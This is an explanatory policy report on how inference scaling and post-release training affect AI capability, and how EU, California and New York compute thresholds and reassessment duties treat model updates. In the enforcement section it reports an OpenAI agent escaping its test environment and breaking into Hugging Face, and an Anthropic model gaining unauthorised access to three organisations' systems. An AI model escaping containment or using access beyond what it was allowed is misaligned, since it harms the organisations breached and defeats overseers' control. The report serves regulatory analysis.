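The gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools. Each of these gains was estimated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort. In general, the larger model's advantage was greater on harder benchmarks, which suggests that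 extra inference is a poor replacement for training compute on the tasks where a small model falls furthest short.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model. Extra inference compute is more effective than extra training if the task is easy enough and the system is good at picking the best answer. The advantage shrinks as the task becomes harder.

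Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated attempts, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson expected the longest range. His token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens would be about 8,000 per question. The AI Security Institute's cyber tests allowed 50 million tokens for a single task, and the models were still improving at that limit. The exchange rate for an agent on a long task could be quite different.

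He finds it harder to dismiss Ord's other route, in which developers use inference compute to produce training data. Developers increasingly build models with fewer weights than the standard formula recommends for their training compute, and the number of weights relative to that recommendation has roughly halved every 15 months. Smaller models take less compute to run, so generating long worked solutions to train a successor also takes less compute. Public data can't show how much developers use smaller models for this.

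### Whether the initial model sets the limit

The main objection to the argument is that the initial model limits how much capability anyone can add later, and Goemans and colleagues partly accept this objection. If the limit is firm, regulators can concentrate on the large training runs that produce the strongest initial models.

A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model up to 256 attempts at every problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Many researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but doesn't teach it anything new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this limit to the lack of a training signal on problems the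 model never solves.

Later work found that some of these reversals came from the test settings. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) examined nine public models and found no reversal that held up after correcting for the number of comparisons. Token limits distorted some results. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, one original model ran out of tokens in 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and each unfinished answer counted as wrong.

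Some reversals were real. With 32,000 tokens per answer and 1,060 problems that Yang had checked against training data, two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their original model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss. Yang also trained four versions of one small model with reinforcement learning. All four fell behind the original at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, but a version fine-tuned on examples stayed ahead of the original throughout.

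The losses came from a small minority of problems. The original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Yang found that 2–3% of the problems the original could solve became practically unsolvable because the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, while other hard problems became several times easier. A test of the original model therefore gives only a rough idea of what an updated version can do.

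*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning made some of them solvable, although the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others as training continued. This is evidence against a fixed limit, but 256 failures don't prove that a problem was impossible for the original model, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 77% chance of failing every time.

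Even if reinforcement learning only makes existing skills more reliable, it can make long tasks feasible. If a task has 20 steps and the model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. An assessment that tested the steps separately before this training would have found that the model already had the skills for all of them.

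A much broader comparison suggests that the limit depends on the kind of task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 versions of mostly open models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. This score stayed stable over time on four of six benchmarks, but kept rising in mathematics.

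They also estimated near-best scores for models with 13 billion weights at the start and end of their data:

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad professional and academic knowledge) | 15% | 52% |

Small models came close to the best scores in mathematics, while larger ones kept a clear lead in knowledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger initial models still have an advantage on knowledge tests after post-training. The table doesn't hold training compute constant, since developers now train small models on far more text. If the pattern extends to dangerous tasks, later training would help a model less when it lacks facts than when it has the facts but reasons poorly.

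OpenAI's o1 shows how much a developer can improve a model with little additional training compute. Epoch AI compares it with GPT-4o, which was probably its starting point. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA-Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5, while the added reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The o1 scores also reflect longer reasoning on each question. But more post-training compute doesn't guarantee further gains this large. Ord notes that xAI used roughly 10^26 operations to post-train Grok 4 without an obvious leap in performance.

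### A rising minimum

Goemans and colleagues reply that as weaker models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the best models do not improve. A person who wants help with a weapon only needs a model that is good enough for the task, and the existence of a better model doesn't make the task harder.

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations reaches a dangerous level of capability at an ordinary token budget. At the rates above, a model trained with 10^25 operations would need 14 to 25 times as many tokens to reach the same level, if the trade-off between training compute and tokens holds for that task. Gundlach and colleagues measured prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, the extra cost would disappear in about one to two years. Epoch AI makes a similar argument against Ord's view that high inference costs will be a lasting burden.

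Although some of that fall comes from new models, it still raises the minimum capability available to everyone, particularly when developers publish the weights. Goemans and colleagues warn that current safety measures largely depend on closed models staying ahead of open ones, whose safeguards are easier to remove. A lead in compute may not guarantee this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that DeepSeek stayed close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of OpenAI's training compute.

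The reply is most convincing for harms that require only a few successes. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* gives the example of someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, who could afford a lot of inference compute for one request. The reply is less convincing where defenders also use AI. If software companies use the best models to find and fix flaws first, an attacker with last year's abilities may find fewer left to exploit.

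### Sorting models and keeping assessments current

Ruiloba Portilla's results are evidence against the claim that a training-compute threshold sorts models badly, but they support the claim that one assessment soon goes out of date. At any given token budget, the models with more training compute scored higher, so a threshold would have picked out the stronger group. But the models trained with about 10^24 operations scored below 70% on GPQA-Diamond with 111,300 tokens and reached 70% with 1.6 million. An assessment at the smaller budget would have underestimated them, even though their ranking hadn't changed.

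Zhang and colleagues also found that compute helps to predict near-best scores. When they applied their estimates to the next period's models, the share of models scoring above the predicted level was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a method that ignored compute. This improvement is modest, as expected if compute is only a rough filter.

A filter based on training compute will rank some weaker models above stronger ones. GPT-5, for example, probably used less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and regulators often count only the small model's training compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

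Lawmakers could account for inference scaling by lowering the training-compute threshold. If users could run models with 14 to 25 times the token budget that lawmakers assumed, a threshold ten times lower would roughly compensate on tasks like GPQA. It would also cover many more models, most of them harmless, and other tasks would need a different adjustment.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't keep assessments up to date, because models above it also gain from more inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues recommend controlling for the range of inference compute when comparing generations of models, especially where safety is at stake. The gpt-oss comparison suggests that larger models gain most from extra tokens on hard tasks. If so, assessments may go out of date fastest for the models that a threshold is meant to catch.

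## How laws count training compute and modifications

A law can partly account for later gains by also counting the compute used to train a model after its release. The EU, California and New York all do this, so a reinforcement-learning update adds to a model's total. But their laws don't count the compute customers use to run the model. A company that modifies someone else's model can also often make it much more capable without taking on any duties.

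### What counts in the EU

The EU AI Act places duties on providers, roughly the companies that develop a general-purpose model and put it on the EU market under their own name. Providers have extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, if their model has "systemic risk", a category for models as capable as the most advanced ones. Under Article 51 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), a model falls into this category by default if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, but the provider can try to show that it doesn't belong there.

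The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate a model's total training compute. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

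Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what to include and exclude.

| Use of compute | Counts towards the 10^25 total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the weights | Yes |
| Generating private training data with a model, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
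| Training older weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that the new model learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate model to score attempts | No |
| Testing the model | No |
| Research that only teaches the staff something | No |

Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pre-training compute. The EU rule also counts later training, which makes a large difference now that some developers use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of each would fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold if only pre-training counted, but its cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is above it.

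The rule on private data also covers much of the compute that developers use to turn long reasoning into training examples. If a model solves a kind of task on 2% of attempts, its developer needs about 50,000 attempts to collect 1,000 solutions, and the compute for all 50,000 counts. The guidelines don't mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the general rule appears to cover them, since training uses them to calculate changes to the weights.

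The table also gives a legal answer to Epoch AI's question about small models that learn from larger ones. The small model's developer counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the much larger amount used to train the model that generated it.

### An update that crosses the line after release

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it in the EU. Six months later, it spends another 2 × 10^24 on a reinforcement-learning update. The total is now

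9 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25

The update alone uses only a fifth of the threshold compute. It brings the model above the threshold because the Commission treats everything the original provider does after the start of the large pre-training run, before or after release, as development of the same model. This includes work that another company does on the provider's behalf.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Since developers usually allocate compute in advance, the two weeks could begin when they commit to the update, before training starts. Providers that start below the threshold should monitor their actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. Small updates also add up, so a developer that spent 10^23 FLOP a week on training this model would reach the threshold in ten weeks.

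The Act's wording leaves some room for dispute over whether compute spent after a model's first release counts toward the total. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes the total as covering work intended to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a developer could argue that later compute doesn't count. The Commission could reply that training for an update still takes place before the updated weights are deployed. The guidelines' instruction to monitor compute throughout the model's life fits the Commission's reading, but a court could decide otherwise.

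Measuring compute is also difficult. Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For an estimate of 9 × 10^24, the true total could be between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. That margin is larger than the update, so the model may already have been over the threshold at release.

Once a model's training compute crosses the threshold, the developer can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The developer of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better case than the developer of one far above the threshold, because the Commission considers how far the total exceeds it. The developer can't rely on its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts behind the decision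 change substantially, as they could after another large update.

### Why an update is not a new model

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider's own modification would have created a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The update in the example uses about 600 times that much compute. The law firm Orrick, which compared the two texts in *EU Commission* (2025), notes that in the final version the original provider's later development never produces a new model.

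The guidelines explain that it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins, because developers work through many linked steps, such as merging weights or compressing a model. Treating all of this work as one model also means that a developer can't restart the count by renaming the model. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base, the Commission's approach would treat them all as one model and add the compute for each stage to the total. A fresh pre-training run would begin a new model, but if it started from old weights, the compute that produced them would still count.

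One drawback is that no update, however large, automatically sends a model back through the process for new models. Keeping the assessment current depends on the Act's continuing duties for models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Those duties don't apply to a model that remains below the threshold, even if an update makes it far more capable.

### The one-third rule for other companies

When a company modifies another developer's model on its own account, the Commission regards the company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

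Model developers often keep that figure secret. If the modifying company doesn't know it and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute one third of the relevant threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models, based on the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough dividing line for general-purpose models

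A company that crosses the threshold has to document its own changes and the data it used for them, but not the whole model. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does by default, and the company takes on the additional duties.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer usually keeps the weights, so it can be unclear which of them counts as the modifier. The guidelines say that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding this.

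To justify such a high threshold, the Commission compares models to other products, which EU guidance may treat as new after an important overhaul but not after every alteration. It expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly, and to change its systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute with a larger model, so companies that start from larger models would cross a fixed threshold more easily.

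The European Commission also presents the rule as a way to support innovation. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, it says the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. In the guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Some modifications may already be large enough to meet it. If post-training took more compute than pre-training, as Digital Applied reports for Cursor's Composer 1.5, a company doing that work on another developer's model would far exceed the threshold.

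### A large gain for 5% of the compute

Suppose a company takes a published model that was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5% of the original amount, on reinforcement learning. The modified model succeeds at 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, up from 10%. One third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company could use more than six times as much compute before reaching the one-third threshold.

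A gain of this kind is plausible. OpenAI's o1 far outscored GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, after extra training that probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's training compute. The one-third rule would not have applied to OpenAI, which was developing its own model, but another company that did the same work on a published model would have been well below its threshold.

The Commission's reasons support treating a very large modification as significant, but they don't show that smaller ones are insignificant. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* similarly argues that a compute test may miss modifications that substantially change a model's behaviour and risks with little computation. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could in principle decide that the company in the example had made a significant change. This seems unlikely, because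 the Commission's questions and answers describe exceeding one third as the specific circumstance in which a company becomes a provider.

The original developer remains responsible for its own model. The Commission says the developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute, which seems to imply that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. This is more realistic for a developer that runs customers' fine-tuning on its own servers than for one that has published its weights and may never learn what others did with them.

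The table compares several cases, assuming that the company in each case offers the result on the EU market.

| Who does the training | Original compute (FLOP) | Added compute (FLOP) | Added share | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | Same model, now above 10^25 |
| Another company | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | Below one third, so not a provider |
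| Another company | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 5% | Below one third, so not a provider |
| Another company that knows the original figure | 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 5% | Below one third, so not a provider |
| Another company that can't estimate the original figure | 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 5% | Above the fallback figure, so a provider |

In the first two rows, the original developer and the other company do the same training on the same weights and produce models with the same total training compute, but only the original developer must notify the Commission.

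The result in the last two rows depends on what the company knows. The fallback figure stays at 3.3 × 10^24 regardless of the original model's size, so it becomes stricter as models grow because it is a smaller share of the original training compute. A developer that keeps its training compute secret may therefore create duties for companies that build on its model.

The guidelines also don't say whether modifications by different companies are counted together. If two companies modified a published model one after the other, and each used 30% of the original training compute, they would increase the model's training compute by 60% in total, but neither would exceed the threshold on its own.

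### The 10^26 line in California and New York

The California and New York laws use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations. The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that amount of compute.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. An update can therefore bring a model under the law after release, as in the EU. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would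 exceed the threshold after an update that used another 2 × 10^25.

New York's original RAISE Act covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the cost test could have excluded models just above the compute threshold.

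New York's legislature removed the cost test and the distillation rule from the RAISE Act and adopted California's definition almost word for word. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A small model that learned from a frontier model's answers will be covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The amended text doesn't mention compute used to generate training data, so it is less clear than the EU guidelines about whether that compute counts.

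Modifications by other companies are even less likely to trigger duties in New York than in the EU. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 test. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, but on a plain reading neither company is a frontier developer. A company that adds 5 × 10^25 to a model already above the threshold isn't one either, even though it may have changed the model a great deal.

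New York also differs from the EU on what separates an update from a new model. The act requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It doesn't define a substantial modification, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts as one. Two companies following their own frameworks could therefore make similar updates and reach different conclusions about whether to publish a report.

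### Pressure to change the EU figure

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

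By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the compute threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The EU did amend the AI Act that summer, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mostly concern deadlines, simpler rules and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without consent. They don't include a new compute threshold, which appears to have remained at 10^25 through early December 2026.

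A higher threshold would apply extra duties to fewer models, but it would also let more models improve after release without those duties. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the model in the first example could receive 40 more updates of the same size before reaching it. The case for accounting for inference scaling supports a lower threshold instead.

Any change to the state laws is likely to be slower. California's lawmakers removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. From 2028, the New York office that administers the RAISE Act must publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the law.

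### Computing power spent by users

The EU and state thresholds count training compute. A customer who raises the token budget from 1 million to 50 million, or makes a hundred attempts instead of one, adds nothing to the model's total or to the compute counted towards the one-third rule.

Adding the compute that one user needs to run a model would barely change the total. Even a hundred long runs take a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, though they might be enough to solve a task that the model failed in testing. Adding up the compute of all users would give a much larger number, but it would mainly measure how widely the model is used.

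There may be an exception when a developer trains on its customers' sessions, as Cursor does. The model's output in those sessions becomes private training data, and under the EU guidelines, providers should count the compute used to generate such data. The guidelines don't discuss customer sessions specifically, so it is unclear whether a provider would have to count the compute used in them.

A new scaffold doesn't add training compute either. In the EU, a company that builds a product around another developer's model may have duties as the provider of an AI system, but building the product doesn't make it the provider of the model. A scaffold like Poetiq's wouldn't change the model's legal status under the compute tests, however much it raised the model's scores.

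The Commission's one way to take such gains into account is to designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as having systemic risk, which it can do if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from an independent scientific panel. Either way, someone first has to notice that the model has become more capable, and the developer of a model below the threshold has no systemic-risk duty to keep testing for this.

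## Legal duties to assess a model again

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act gives developers of models above the 10^25 threshold a continuing duty to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't say how often they must repeat this work. The Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, is more specific. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed it. Companies that didn't sign must comply in some other way. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs how the European Commission judges these alternatives.

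### Lighter tests and monitoring

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to complete a full assessment before it releases a model. The company identifies the systemic risks the model could create, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. After the release, it runs lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, which don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations.

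Under Measure 1.2, the company chooses the trigger points for the lighter tests. It may define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or "affordances", which include the tools a model can use. For example, it might test every month or whenever it gives the model a new tool. The Code doesn't set an interval or an amount, but the company must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, the document that explains how it manages risk. It must give that document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A company that counted only training compute would have to explain why it didn't need to test the model again after a tenfold increase in its token budget.

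If the lighter tests suggest that the risk has grown, the company must examine it more closely or repeat the full assessment. It must do the same if information from serious incidents, or from the monitoring that Measure 3.5 requires after release, suggests that the risk has grown. The Code suggests several monitoring methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, public leaderboards and searches of software repositories. Such a search could find a published scaffold like Poetiq's.

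The company must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions it has released, and to the matching versions with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days. These provisions help when outsiders are the first to find a capability gain. However, the company writes the criteria for selecting evaluators, and the Code requires only an "adequate number" of them.

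### When a company must update its report

By the time the company releases a model, it gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must include a safety margin that allows for later capability gains and for weak elicitation during testing. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

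Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. Examples include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute. An update must be based on a new full assessment, although the company can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

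If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the assessment and the report before it makes the change available. For other developments, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of them. The table applies these rules to typical cases.

| Change after release | What the Code requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's reinforcement-learning update makes the model materially more capable | New assessment and updated report | Before customers get the update |
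| The developer adds a tool or allows a much larger token budget | The same, if the effect is material | Before customers get the change |
| An outsider's scaffold makes the model materially more capable | The same | A reasonable time after the developer learns of it |
| Another company's similar model almost causes a serious incident | The same, if it materially undermines the justification | A reasonable time after the developer learns of it |
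| Many small updates change the model | Updated report, if the model is among the developer's most capable | At least every six months |

Price cuts are harder to classify. A cut as large as OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 Luna could undermine a justification that relied on attackers using a small budget. But a new price isn't obviously a deliberate change to the model, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to finish a new assessment before cutting the price.

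The AI Office may also receive a report after the model is released. A company normally has five business days to share an approved update. If it wants to release a model sooner, it can take up to 15 business days to provide a report, as long as it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding but can omit the detailed test results.

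The six-month rule applies to a company's most capable models on the market, whether or not the company thinks that anything material has changed. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

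### Whether EU rules ignore inference compute

The EU's threshold counts only the compute used to train a model, but the Code also covers the compute used to run it (inference compute). Measure 1.2 lists inference compute as a possible trigger point, and Measure 7.6 lists it as a reason for a new report. The common criticism that EU rules ignore inference compute therefore applies to the threshold but not to the Code. Under the Code's appendix on testing, companies must elicit a model's abilities by methods such as adapting its inference compute, scaffold and tools. Their elicitation must at least match the elicitation abilities of people likely to misuse the model, and the software that customers are expected to build around it.

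The Code still covers a model below the threshold only if the Commission has designated it as having systemic risk, no matter how much a larger token budget improves the model.

The Code also does not specify a token budget or require a capability curve. A company could test at 2.5 million tokens per task if it considered that a realistic budget for an attacker. But the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, so this budget would be hard to defend in cybersecurity now that the AI Security Institute has published results at 50 million. In areas with less published research, the AI Office would have less to compare the company's choice with.

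### Models that count as similarly safe

The "similarly safe or safer" exemption lets a company avoid repeating work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already examined. The company first needs a safe reference model, which must either have passed a full assessment or have come onto the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

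It then compares the new model with the reference for each risk. The new model qualifies if:

- the company doesn't foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm
- it scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk
- no other known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, would materially raise the risk

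For example, a company might release a small, cheap model that scores below its assessed flagship on general tests and on tests of virology knowledge. If the model also meets the other conditions for biological risk, the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access for that risk under Measure 3.5. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company doesn't have to produce the six-month report either. It must still update its report if something materially undermines the safety justification.

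Lightweight benchmarks predict later gains poorly. Two models can score the same on short questions while one makes much better use of 50 million tokens, as newer models generally did in the AI Security Institute's study. The company must consider such a difference if it knows of it, but a lightweight test may not reveal it.

The exemption can also continue after the evidence for it no longer holds. If a new scaffold showed that the reference model was dangerous, that model would lose its status as a reference. The company would then have six months to find another reference model or complete the work it had skipped on the models that relied on the old one.

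### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Office can now demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). The rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August. They cover how a provider must give access to its model and how the Commission chooses independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

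The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

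The requests followed two incidents during company tests. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient.

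Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The last two overlap with Measure 3.5, so the AI Office has begun to ask about part of the work that should reveal later capability gains. But the reported investigations concern models that escaped from tests, not a company that failed to reassess a model already on the market, so they don't yet show how the AI Office would decide whether a change was material.

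The investigations may also narrow what the Act covers. Constantin reports that some lawyers think its research exemption covers testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the Act may not require companies to report future ones. If the exemption covers testing, the Commission would have less power over what happens while a company tests an update before release.

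In extreme cases that fall under the Act, the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have more time and must bring them into compliance by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

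Staffing limits how many decisions the AI Office can check. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reported that the office's safety unit had just over 40 people in June 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people and assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. If 15 companies each submitted six-monthly reports on two models, the unit would receive 60 a year, as well as reports on new models and material changes.

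Even with more staff, the AI Office would have trouble comparing the reports. GovAI finds that companies use different methods, baselines and formats to evaluate biological risk, and that outsiders can see little of how companies monitor and respond to findings after release. Martino Lena adds that companies don't have to disclose that they made some important choices, including when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without requiring particular choices.

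### High-risk AI systems

A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These rules apply to the finished system, not to any general-purpose model inside it. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the assessment itself.

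Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes aren't substantial modifications if the provider planned them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

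Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants. Its documentation says that the system will retrain on new applications every month, and limits how much its accuracy may change. Retraining within those limits doesn't require another assessment. The company probably does need one if it makes an unplanned replacement of the underlying language model, and the new model makes the system less accurate for some groups of applicants. Using the system to choose which employees to dismiss would also require another assessment, because that is a new purpose.

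This approach suits systems that change too often for anyone to assess every version. The provider assesses the updating procedure and its limits instead of a single set of weights. But the approach works only for changes the provider can describe beforehand. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know which new abilities an update will bring.

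Nobody has had to apply Article 43(4) yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate reassessment mainly through disclosure. Both laws require a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers set their own criteria for what counts as a substantial modification and publish them in their risk frameworks. California's rules already apply, but New York's don't yet.

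*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws as they stood in January 2026, before New York finalised its text. Both laws require a large developer to review its framework every year and publish any material changes within 30 days.

A developer could base its criteria on training compute, test scores or new tools, and the laws don't require it to include inference compute. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a customer who raises the token budget on an already available model, or an outsider who builds a better scaffold for it, doesn't deploy a new version. A developer could choose to write another report after such gains, but an official would find it difficult to insist on one if the framework didn't mention them.

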